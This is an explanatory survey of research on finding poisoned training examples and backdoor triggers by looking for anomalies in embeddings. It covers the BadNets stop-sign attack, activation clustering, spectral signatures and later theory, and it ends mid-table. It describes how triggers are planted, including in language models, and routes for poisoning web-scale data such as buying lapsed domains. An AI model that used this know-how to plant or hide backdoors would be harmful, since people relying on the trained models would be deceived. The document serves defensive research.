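# Detecting planted backdoors in training data by looking for anomalies in embeddings

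## What planted patterns are and how embeddings are used to look for them

A backdoor is a rule that a machine-learning model learns in training and follows only when a certain pattern appears in its input; the model behaves normally otherwise. Someone who can add examples to the training set can plant such a rule. Training sets now contain millions or billions of examples, more than any team can read, so reviewers often turn each example into a vector, called its embedding, and search for groups of vectors that are unusual compared with the rest. This method has found every planted example in some experiments and none in others. It also flags many unusual examples that nobody planted.

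### A sticker on a stop sign

Much of the field starts from an example in *BadNets* (2017). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a network that had to sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of stop signs, changed the labels of those images to "speed limit", added them to the training set and trained the network on it.

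Each altered image is a *poisoned example*, a training example that someone added or altered to change what the model learns. The yellow square is the *trigger*, the pattern that activates the backdoor. "Speed limit" is the *target output*, the label or behaviour that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. Ordinary training adjusts the network to predict the labels in its training set. Here, stop signs with a yellow square have the label "speed limit", so the network learns to give them that label while still recognising other stop signs correctly.

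The backdoored network classified 89.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and his co-authors then put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A car that relied on this network might drive through the junction without stopping.

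That 90.3% is an *attack success rate*, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model gives the target output. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, define it alongside ordinary accuracy, in effect as follows:

$$\text{accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{I}\big(F(x)=y\big), \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y\neq t}\,\mathbb{I}\big(F(T(x))=t\big)$$

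Here $F$ is the classifier, $x$ an input with true label $y$, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger, and $t$ the target output; $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The condition $y \neq t$ excludes real speed-limit signs, which the model should label "speed limit" anyway. $T$ occurs only in the second formula, so a tester who does not know about the yellow square can measure accuracy but cannot test for the backdoor. Using part of the suspect data as a test set does not help either, because the stickered stop signs in that part are also labeled "speed limit" and the network's wrong answers count as correct.

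The per-class accuracies do show a weak sign of the backdoor. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But an engineer who saw a five-point drop in one class of a small dataset would probably blame chance, and the network that Gu and colleagues trained with a flower as its trigger had a slightly higher average accuracy than the network without a backdoor.

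Their attacker was a dishonest company that a customer hires to do all of the training. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, repeated the stop-sign attack with a weaker attacker, who can change some of the training examples and their labels but cannot interfere with the training or the finished model. Data reviewers are concerned with this second kind of attacker.

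Later attacks in the research literature used triggers other than stickers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces backdoor attacks from images to text classifiers and then to models that generate text. In text classifiers, the trigger was at first a word or phrase and later a writing style or sentence structure. In models that generate text, the target output can be something other than a label, such as compliance with harmful requests, a slanted opinion or computer code with a security hole.

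### Why vectors show what pixels hide

A neural network works in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before, until the last one gives the answer. An embedding of an input is the set of numbers computed by the layer just before the last. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) treats "activation", "embedding", "feature" and "representation" as synonyms.

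Two photographs of stop signs, one taken at noon and one at dusk, may differ in nearly every pixel. Because both are labeled "stop", training doesn't push the network to preserve the difference. Most of it has gone by the late layers, so the two vectors lie close together. Similarly, "The film drags" and "I kept checking my watch" have no words in common, but a text classifier that has learned to spot negative reviews will tend to put them near each other.

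Chen and colleagues compared clustering on raw pixels with clustering on embeddings. They poisoned 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits, used a standard clustering algorithm to split every class in two, and checked the split against the true division into poisoned and clean images. The split was correct for 58.6% of the images when the algorithm used raw pixels and for 99.97% when it used embeddings. Labeling every image clean would have been correct for about 90%.

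Their explanation is that the poisoned network reaches the same answer for different reasons. It labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because of how the sign looks, but it gives the stickered stop sign that label because it detects both a stop sign and a sticker, and its late layers still represent both. Gu and colleagues had already seen a hint of this in one of their networks, where groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists several forms the trace can take: a cluster of embeddings, a single neuron that responds too strongly, and a shared direction in the vector space.

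Some evidence suggests that language models behave the same way. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that, in a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a planted backdoor, inputs with a trigger lay outside the region that normal inputs occupy. This finding is only suggestive because it rests on a two-dimensional map of the vectors.

### Whose embedding?

All of this assumes that the embedding comes from a model trained on the suspect data, and such a model may have learned the trigger. A reviewer can also run the suspect examples through an encoder (a network that produces embeddings) trained on other data. That encoder has had no chance to learn that yellow squares matter.

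In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned a standard dataset of small photographs and trained two networks on it, one with labels and one without. The poisoned images formed their own cluster in the embeddings of the network trained with labels, but lay among images of whatever they actually depicted in the embeddings of the other. The network trained without labels was not strictly independent of the suspect data, since it had trained on the same images. Huang and colleagues think it failed to learn the trigger because its training heavily distorts every image, which damages small patterns, and because without labels it had no target output to associate with the trigger.

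Zhang and colleagues tested an intermediate case that is common in practice, in which a ready-made encoder stays fixed and only a few final layers are trained on the suspect data. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the target class. The clustering method of Chen and colleagues found 72% of them when the trigger was a patch, but none when it was a pattern blended into the picture. Before any cleaning, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with the patch and 89% with the blended pattern, so a model can learn a backdoor that barely shows in its embeddings.

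An independent encoder is still useful, but the reviewer has to ask it a different question. It will place a stickered stop sign among other stop signs, where it belongs, and there the label "speed limit" looks wrong. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, apply this idea to images with captions. One of their six measures finds the $k$ images nearest to image $i$ and asks whether their captions resemble the caption of $i$:

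$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \langle e(y_i),\, e(y_j)\rangle$$

$N(i)$ is the set of images neighbouring image $i$, $y_i$ is the caption of image $i$, $e$ turns a caption into an embedding, and the angle brackets denote the similarity between two embeddings. A low value means that the image's caption is unlike the captions of its neighbours.

This kind of comparison cannot detect an attack that leaves the labels correct. Huang and colleagues also tested such an attack. The network trained with labels still grouped the poisoned images into a cluster, while the network trained without labels placed them with the rest of their class, which matched their labels. The two kinds of embedding miss different attacks, so a clean result from one is little evidence of what the other would show. A borrowed encoder may also contain a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues consider the worst case, in which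 one dishonest supplier provides both the encoder and the data and uses the same trigger in each.

### One odd example, or many that are odd in the same way

Any large dataset of traffic signs contains outliers, which are single examples that are each unusual for a different reason, such as a stop sign covered in snow, one behind branches, or one that an annotator mislabeled. A consistent pattern is a set of examples that are unusual for the same reason, such as two hundred stop signs from different streets that all have a yellow square in the same place and the same wrong label.

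Planted backdoors are usually of this second kind because of how training works. Each example changes the model's parameters slightly, and the effect of a single odd example is mostly lost among the changes from all the others. Examples that share a trigger and a target output push the parameters in the same direction, so their effects add up. In Li and colleagues' analysis, an attack's strength depends on how often the pattern occurs and how much the examples carrying it reinforce one another. *SCOUT* (2025) notes that each poisoned sentence in a text dataset may read quite naturally, with the link between trigger and label visible only across many sentences.

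If the attack needs the pattern, disguising the pattern should weaken the attack. Li and colleagues tested this by altering three attacks to evade their own filter, with mixed results. One disguise cut the share of the poison that the filter found from 100% to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filter also fell, from 87% to 8%. With a different attack, the share found fell from 100% to 13%, and the attack worked as well as before. The argument is therefore a good reason to look for patterns, but it doesn't guarantee that a given measure will find them.

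Even a tiny share of a large dataset can be thousands of examples. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough for certain attacks, which is 4,000 examples in a corpus of 400 million. For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share. Some attacks also have no trigger to find. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from poisoning that works without changing the input when the model is used, such as an attempt to make a model misclassify one particular image.

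### Where poison gets in

Web scraping is the best-measured route for planting data. Many image datasets are lists of links with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If the domain behind a link has lapsed, whoever buys it can choose what later users download. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two very large public datasets. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain controls the image but not the caption, which limits the kinds of mismatch a reviewer can expect to find. Wikipedia has a related weakness, because a snapshot can preserve a malicious edit that moderators undo minutes later. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied later adopted integrity checks.

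Crowd workers often write the labels, and Chen and colleagues name them as possible attackers, together with dishonest curators. Zhang and colleagues add the data vendor, who can deliver a dataset that is already poisoned. Attackers can also use user feedback. Goldblum and colleagues give the examples of the chatbot Tay and commercial spam filters, where outsiders could send material straight to the system that learned from it. Insiders are probably the hardest case, because a curator with write access may be able to change both an example and its *provenance*, the record of where it came from and who handled it. A reviewer would otherwise use that record to resolve doubts about the example.

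Inspecting the training data can't reveal a backdoor that someone adds by changing the model directly. The dishonest trainer that Gu and colleagues imagined could set the network's parameters by hand without altering the dataset.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Li and colleagues report that, on average over 19 attack set-ups, their filter removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Suppose a filter with exactly those rates runs on 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 are poisoned.

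| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 984 | 16 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 5,346 | 93,654 | 99,000 |
| Total | 6,330 | 93,670 | 100,000 |

The *poisoning rate* is 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. *Recall*, the share of poisoned examples that the check flags, is 984 in 1,000, or 98.4%. Each of the 5,346 clean examples in the first column is a *false positive*. *Precision*, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, is 984 in 6,330, or about 16%. Despite the high recall, about five out of six examples the reviewer receives are clean.

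Li and colleagues' filter had zero recall against one attack at every poisoning rate they tried below 5%. On collections with no poison, it still removed 5 to 10% of the examples when the data had a single source and 20% when it mixed several, so its precision was necessarily zero. Even with high recall, a filter can miss enough poison for an attack to work. In another test, the filter found most of the poison, but removing only those examples and keeping every clean one still left an attack success rate of 79%. Removing every poisoned example lowered it to 1.6%.

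Poisoning rates need checking because writers use different denominators. Chen and colleagues describe one class of film reviews as 10% poisoned, and their method split it into 4,798 clean reviews and 479 poisoned ones. The 479 are 10% of the number of clean reviews, 9.1% of all reviews in the class, and a smaller share of the whole training set.

A *flagged group* is a set of examples that a map or a test has marked as anomalous but that nobody has yet ruled on. A reviewer can draw on several kinds of evidence to make that ruling. Theory gives the conditions under which poisoned and clean examples separate. In controlled experiments, researchers plant the poison themselves, so they can count what a check finds and what it misses. Studies of clean data measure how often the same check raises false alarms. They also turn up natural backdoors, which are patterns that work as triggers although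 nobody planted them. The few known cases show what attackers have done outside the laboratory. Retraining a model with and without the flagged group tests whether the model learns anything unwanted from those examples.

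## Theory: when planted examples can be separated from clean ones

In a poisoned set of traffic signs, the class "speed limit" contains both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) worked out how far apart the embeddings of two such groups must be for a simple test to separate them. Their theorem assumes this distance and does not prove that training a network will produce it. For that, they rely on experiments and the intuition that amplifying whatever predicts the label helps a network classify images.

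### How a small group changes the spread of its class

Let $D$ be the distribution of clean embeddings in one class, $W$ the distribution of planted ones, and $\varepsilon$ the planted share of the class (a poisoning rate per class, not per training set). The class as a whole has the distribution

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon W$$

The two means are $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$, and the gap between them is $\Delta = \mu_D - \mu_W$. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ describe how widely each group spreads in every direction. A group with covariance $\Sigma$ has variance $u^\top \Sigma u$ along a unit vector $u$.

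The mean of the class, $\mu_F$, lies on the line between the two group means. The clean mean is $\varepsilon\Delta$ away from it, and the planted mean is $(1-\varepsilon)\Delta$ away on the other side. Measuring each group's spread from $\mu_F$ instead of from the group's own mean therefore adds a term for that offset:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(X-\mu_F)(X-\mu_F)^\top\big] = \Sigma_D + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top$$

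$$\mathbb{E}_{W}\big[(X-\mu_F)(X-\mu_F)^\top\big] = \Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$$

To get the covariance of the whole class, weight the first line by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, and add. The coefficients of $\Delta\Delta^\top$ come to $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, so

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

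The first two terms are the ordinary spread inside the groups. The last term adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle u,\Delta\rangle^2$ to the variance in direction $u$. This addition is largest when $u$ points from one mean to the other and zero when $u$ is perpendicular to that line. If it is large compared with the ordinary spread, the direction in which the class spreads most, $v$, must point nearly along the line between the means. In the spectral signature test, a reviewer computes $v$, which does not require knowing which examples are planted, and then looks at the examples that lie far out along it.

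How large is large enough? Suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the test works if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here, "works" means that, for some threshold along $v$, less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the planted ones lie within it.

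If $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the gap between the means must be at least $\sqrt{120}$, or about 11. At that gap, the planted group adds a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 120 = 5.7$ along the line between the means, while the spread within each group contributes at most 1, and $v$ lies within 25 degrees of that line. Along $v$, the means are still about 10 apart. With the threshold halfway between them, an example must lie about 4.5 standard deviations from its own group's mean to fall on the wrong side. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, limits such examples to about one in twenty.

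At $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ the required gap is $\sqrt{6000}$, or about 77. The planted group must add almost the same variance as before (now 6.0), but because it is one-fiftieth the size, it has to lie about seven times as far away to do so.

The guarantee also allows many false positives. In a class of 10,000 examples with 500 planted, a test that flags 475 planted examples and almost 475 clean ones would satisfy it. The guarantee applies to whole distributions, whereas a reviewer has a finite sample. For finite samples, Tran and colleagues raise the constant from 6 to 10 and require a number of examples on the order of $d\log n/\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of coordinates in each embedding. The result then holds with probability at least 9/10. With 4,096 coordinates, a common size in language models, and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, $d/\varepsilon$ alone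 is about 4 million.

In a finite sample, the planted group must also add enough variance, or the direction of greatest spread carries no information about it. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), which is about compressing language models and catching their errors, not backdoors, describes this result from random matrix theory. Chance alone makes a finite sample spread more in some directions than in others, and a real direction that adds too little variance can't be distinguished from these. In the textbook case, where the noise has variance 1 in every direction, the added variance must exceed $\sqrt{d/n}$. For a class of 5,000 examples with 500 coordinates each, the two conditions compare as follows.

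| Planted share of the class | Gap below which $v$ is lost in noise | Gap that suffices for the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 11 |
| 1% | 5.7 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 77 |

The middle column is optimistic because real classes are not evenly spread. It also concerns only whether the direction shows up. At a gap of 3, a reviewer could see that the class is stretched but could not tell which examples are responsible, because the two groups would overlap heavily along $v$.

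The test may well succeed for gaps between the two columns, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Chebyshev's inequality makes it cautious. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread in all directions, a gap of 6 at $\varepsilon = 5\%$ would leave fewer than 1 in 200 of either group on the wrong side. Tran and colleagues' figures for cars planted among cats allow a rough check on real embeddings. Adding the cars moved the mean of the class by 7.3, which implies a gap of about 81 if there were 500 cars and 5,000 cats, as in their plots. The cats' standard deviation was about 14 in its widest direction, so the condition would require a gap of about 117. The condition therefore fails, but their test still removed all or nearly all of the planted cars.

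The derivation doesn't use labels, triggers or intentions, so the theorem can predict when a group will stand out but not what the group is. For a reviewer, this matters more than the constants. $W$ could be the 5% of speed-limit signs photographed at night, or through one camera with a smudged lens, and if the gap is 11, the theorem applies in full. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", to see whether a more varied class would hide planted cars, and it did not. But a class of 95% cats and 5% dogs has exactly the form $(1-\varepsilon)D + \varepsilon W$, even though no attacker is involved.

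### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that better statistics cannot remove this ambiguity. Tran and colleagues borrowed their tools from robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data. Its guarantees depend on knowing something about the uncorrupted data, for instance that extreme values are as rare as under a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

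In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then leaned towards "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else, so the hat is a trigger. But a clean collection could plausibly include cats in hats too. If an attacker and a hobbyist who dresses up cats assembled identical collections, any method that looks only at the examples would give the same result for both, and would be wrong about one of them.

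An attacker may not need to change the training data, because clean data can contain natural backdoors, which are ordinary features that act as triggers. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where adding antlers to other animals and objects makes a classifier more likely to label them "deer". A detector that flagged the tennis balls would have found a feature that works as a trigger, but it would be wrong to treat that feature as planted.

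Every defence therefore depends on some assumption about the data or the attack, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by these assumptions.

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the embedding | Poison that the network represents much like the clean examples of its class |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small change to the pixels | Triggers of another form, such as a hat |
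| Poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones | Correctly labelled poison, which can fit in with the rest of its class |
| The features a model needs each occur in more clean examples than an attacker can plant | Real datasets, where many useful features are rare |

The separation condition applies to the top row, where whether poison can be separated depends in large part on its labels. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, mislabelled poison often forms its own group among the embeddings, while correctly labelled poison tends to lie on or near the region that legitimate examples occupy.

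Only the assumption in the bottom row allows a proof that no attack below a certain size can succeed. The defender trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers, so a few planted examples can reach only a few of the models. However, each model sees little data and misses the rare features. In practice, such proofs cover only small numbers of planted examples unless the defender accepts a large loss of accuracy.

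An attacker who knows which defence a reviewer uses can design an attack that violates its assumption.

Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with examples and do not state it as a theorem. It applies only to a reviewer who has nothing but the dataset, and most reviewers have more. They know that a stop sign should not be labeled "speed limit", which is already an assumption about what correct data look like. That assumption makes the yellow squares much more suspicious than the hats, although the mislabeling may not be malicious, since a fault in an annotation tool could mislabel every image from one source. Reviewers may also have provenance records or a sample of data that they trust. The argument is best read as a reason to obtain such information, since the embeddings cannot supply it.

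### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues respond to their own result by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, an assumption they think an attacker would be worse off breaking. They reason that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

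A feature, in their definition, is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a red square". To measure its strength, they train many models on random subsets of the training set and group the models by $k$, the number of training examples with the feature that each one saw. Let $g(k)$ be the average output of these models on examples that have the feature and that they did not train on. The output is a margin, the model's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other. The strength of the feature is

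$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or how much one more example with the feature changes the model. They tried this on CIFAR-10 with a red square planted in 1% of the images and the labels of those images changed to a single class. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more images with red squares a model had seen, the larger its margin on other images with red squares. Its margin on clean images stayed flat.

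A reviewer does not know the trigger in advance (a red square, for example), so the method has to search all possible groups of examples. It uses an existing technique called datamodels, which estimates a weight for how much including example $j$ in training changes the output on example $i$, for every pair of training examples. Images that share a trigger raise one another's margins, so their weights form a block with an unusually high sum in the square table of weights. Finding the strongest feature means finding that block.

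Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best block consists of exactly the poisoned examples, under conditions that are worth spelling out:

- The trigger must be stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples, and by a sufficient amount. That amount grows with the size of the dataset and with the error of the datamodel weights.
- The defender must know how many examples are poisoned.
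- The search must find the true optimum. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. A commercial solver needed several days for a simplified version.

So they run a different version from the one the proof covers. They guess several sizes for the poisoned group, run a quick local search from 1,000 random starting points for each size, and score every example by how often it appears in the groups the searches return.

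They tested the approach in eight settings on CIFAR-10, four with changed labels and four with correct ones, at poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. They first checked the assumption, using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. In seven settings, the estimated strength ranked a poisoned image above a clean one 97.0% to 99.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the eighth, which had changed labels and 5% poison, the figure was 60.9%.

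The method failed because a random half of the data already contained enough poison to teach the model the backdoor fully, so one more example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues repeated the measurement with random 30% subsets, the figure rose to 99.3%. They had justified their assumption by noting that the output on triggered inputs starts low and ends high, so it must climb steeply somewhere. That is true, but the method measures the slope at only one point, and a reviewer who doesn't know the poisoning rate cannot tell whether the output climbs steeply there.

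The local search, which runs without information about which images are poisoned, ranked them correctly 74% to 96% of the time. Removing the 10% of examples with the highest scores (20% in the setting that had failed) and retraining was still enough to disable the backdoors. The models' accuracy on triggered test images rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%, while their accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

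Other methods did worse than the strongest-feature method in some of these tests and better in others. In one setting with changed labels and 1.5% poison, accuracy on triggered images was 20% without a defence, still 20% after the clustering method of Chen and colleagues, and 31% after Khaddaj and colleagues' own implementation of the spectral signature test. Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help with clean ones, beat the strongest-feature method in six of the eight settings. In another setting, with correctly labelled poison, it reached 71%, compared with 85% for the strongest-feature method. The case for the new assumption is therefore that it worked in every setting Khaddaj and colleagues tried, even though another method usually gave better results.

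Reviewers need to interpret the output with care because most of the removed examples will be clean. If 1.5% of 50,000 images are poisoned and the method removes 10%, it removes 5,000 images, of which at most 750, or 15%, can be poisoned. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the method will rank the examples that carry it highest. Khaddaj and colleagues could argue that such a feature is a weakness of the model wherever it came from. That is fair if the aim is a robust model, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a data vendor acted in bad faith.

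Each setting also requires 100,000 training runs, which is feasible for a small network on small images but not for a large language model.

### Whether an attack that works must leave a trace

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) showed that three things jointly determine how well a backdoor works: the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the shift that the trigger causes, and the distribution of the clean data. These correspond closely to $\varepsilon$, $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ in the separation condition. However, no general theorem about embeddings establishes that poison strong enough to work is also strong enough to detect. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on learning under backdoor attacks, reports that theory explaining such attacks is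 limited. Several results from 2025 and 2026 partly address whether effective poison is always detectable.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) compare a training set known to be clean with a suspect version of it. They train a model on each and find, for any input, the set of labels that are plausible at a chosen error level. If the backdoor works on an input with the trigger, the clean model's set excludes the target output and the poisoned model's set contains only that output, so the two sets share no label. With two independent clean samples, the sets should have no label in common at most 9.75% of the time at an error level of 5%, so frequent disagreement is evidence of poisoning. The test runs in polynomial time, unlike the exact search for the strongest feature.

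The theorem relies heavily on its definitions, since Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as effective only if it separates the two sets in this way. The test also needs inputs that contain the trigger. With 500 of these, its error rates came within 1.2 percentage points of the best earlier method on two image datasets. Worryingly, on CIFAR-10 the test flagged 9.8% of the images with a trigger even when neither model had been trained on poisoned data, because the images themselves were unusual.

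All of this is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues, because the clean training set supplies the outside information that their argument requires. Newer detectors also need outside information. *SCR* (2026) assumes that the defender has a small set of labelled examples known to be clean, but does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target output or even whether any data is poisoned.

Granziol and Flynn (2025) argue in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* that the trace of a planted trigger appears in how the trained model responds, and mostly not in the raw data. A small trigger on a small share of the inputs changes the data's covariance too little to create a new outlying direction, which agrees with what Tran and colleagues found when they ran their test on pixels. But the trigger has to change the model's answer, so the loss must change sharply along the trigger's direction.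 This produces an outlier in the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. For linear regression on random data, they prove that the model's weights align with the trigger, more strongly as the poisoning rate rises, and they report experiments showing the same pattern in modern image networks. The argument requires a small trigger that does not coincide with a direction to which the model already responds strongly. It gives some theoretical support for examining a model trained on the suspect data, though it concerns the model's sensitivity and not its embeddings.

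*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that poison need not come in groups: under certain conditions on the data, a single planted example can install a backdoor in linear models and in a common type of neural network. For one example in a class of 5,000, the condition of Tran and colleagues would require a gap of about 173 standard deviations. Their finite-sample version could not apply at all, because the number of examples it requires grows faster than the class itself when $\varepsilon = 1/n$. The paper expressly sets aside whether such an example would escape detection, and a single extreme outlier might be easy to spot. But the theory does not guarantee that methods that look for many examples with something in common would find it.

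Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies what a defender can learn once some triggers are known. Blocking the known triggers achieves little if the trigger is a rule that covers endless phrases, such as a style of writing. Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot plant a rule that works like a secret key, easy for the attacker to use and impossible for anyone else to work out, if the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. A training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples has learned the rule from them, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution, can run the same procedure and learn it too. If a rule is too hard to learn from labelled examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

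Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the theorem. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and when the rule was designed to be unlearnable, both stayed at chance. Kaneko distinguishes this result from detection. The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples correctly sorted into triggered and normal, so it doesn't help reviewers find the poisoned ones. Once reviewers have confirmed that a flagged group is poison, they may be able to recover the whole rule from it if the group is large and representative enough.

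## Controlled experiments on labelled image and text data

The separation condition assumes a gap between planted and clean embeddings. Experiments on datasets with class labels show whether training produces this gap and how much of the poison a check then finds. Most later work builds on two methods from 2018, which researchers tested that year on small classifiers and images at most 32 pixels wide. The methods' success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods kept much of their design, including some of its weaknesses.

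### Splitting each class in two

*Activation clustering*, a method from Chen and colleagues, starts by training a network normally on the suspect data. The reviewer then runs every training example through the trained network and records the last hidden layer's output as that example's embedding. On handwritten digits, using this layer alone worked better than combining it with earlier layers, which mostly represent simple visual features and may only add noise.

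Next, the reviewer sorts the embeddings by labelled class and examines each class separately, so the stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" are compared only with real speed-limit signs. Within each class, independent component analysis reduces every embedding to ten numbers. This helps because clustering relies on distances, and in a space with thousands of coordinates, a point's near and far neighbours are almost equally far from it. Six or fourteen numbers worked about as well as ten.

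The last step is 2-means clustering. The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the assigning and moving until the assignments stop changing.

This procedure separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) almost perfectly when 10% of each class was poisoned, while the version on raw pixels sorted only 58.6% of the images correctly. With 33% poisoned, the pixel version improved to 90.8%, so the embeddings helped more at the lower poisoning rate. On traffic signs, the separation was perfect with 15% or 33% of a class poisoned. Chen and colleagues could not get a backdoor to work on traffic signs with 10% or less poisoned, so the experiment does not show how well the procedure detects backdoors at those rates.

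Chen and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a more varied class. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and planted 4s, 5s and 6s in it. Because this class has natural subgroups, 2-means might have separated the 7s from the 8s instead of the clean images from the poisoned ones. It still classified 99.9% of the images correctly as clean or poisoned. They think this is because the network had to learn to distinguish 7s from 4s but not 7s from 8s, which shared a label.

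In their text experiment, they took positive film reviews, added the nonsense word "travelerthehorse" to the end of each, labelled them negative and put them in the training set. 2-means returned two groups, and the smaller one consisted of exactly the 479 planted reviews.

Chen and colleagues suggest short summaries to help reviewers who don't already know which groups contain planted examples. For text, they ran a topic model, which lists words that tend to occur together, on each group separately. The words for the larger group included "bad" and "dull". Those for the smaller group included the nonsense word along with "good", "fun" and "funny", which are unexpected top words for negative reviews. For images, they made a mosaic of thumbnails and an average of all the pictures in the group. The mosaic of one group labelled "speed limit" consisted of stop signs with sticky notes on them.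 Reviewers can read these summaries without understanding embeddings, and the summaries may be the most useful part of the method for a review team.

### Judging the two groups

2-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so the reviewer needs a method for deciding whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three methods.

The test that takes the least computation compares the relative sizes of the groups within a class. For example, if an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class, a group with less than 20% of its examples is suspicious. Clean classes should split more evenly.

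Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. For an example $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to the members of the other group. Its score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

and the score of the class is the average over all examples. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when the boundary between them is arbitrary.

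The method that needs the most computation is *exclusionary reclassification*. The reviewer removes one group, trains a new network without it and uses that network to classify the removed examples. Let $l$ be the number given their dataset label, and $p$ the number given the most common other label. A network trained without the stickered stop signs should classify them as stop signs, so a ratio $l/p$ below 1 suggests poison.

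Chen and colleagues applied all three to poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. Five of these classes show the range of the results.

| Class | Smaller group, poisoned / clean | Silhouette, poisoned / clean | $l/p$, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.2 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.4 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 15.5 |
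| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 5.8 |
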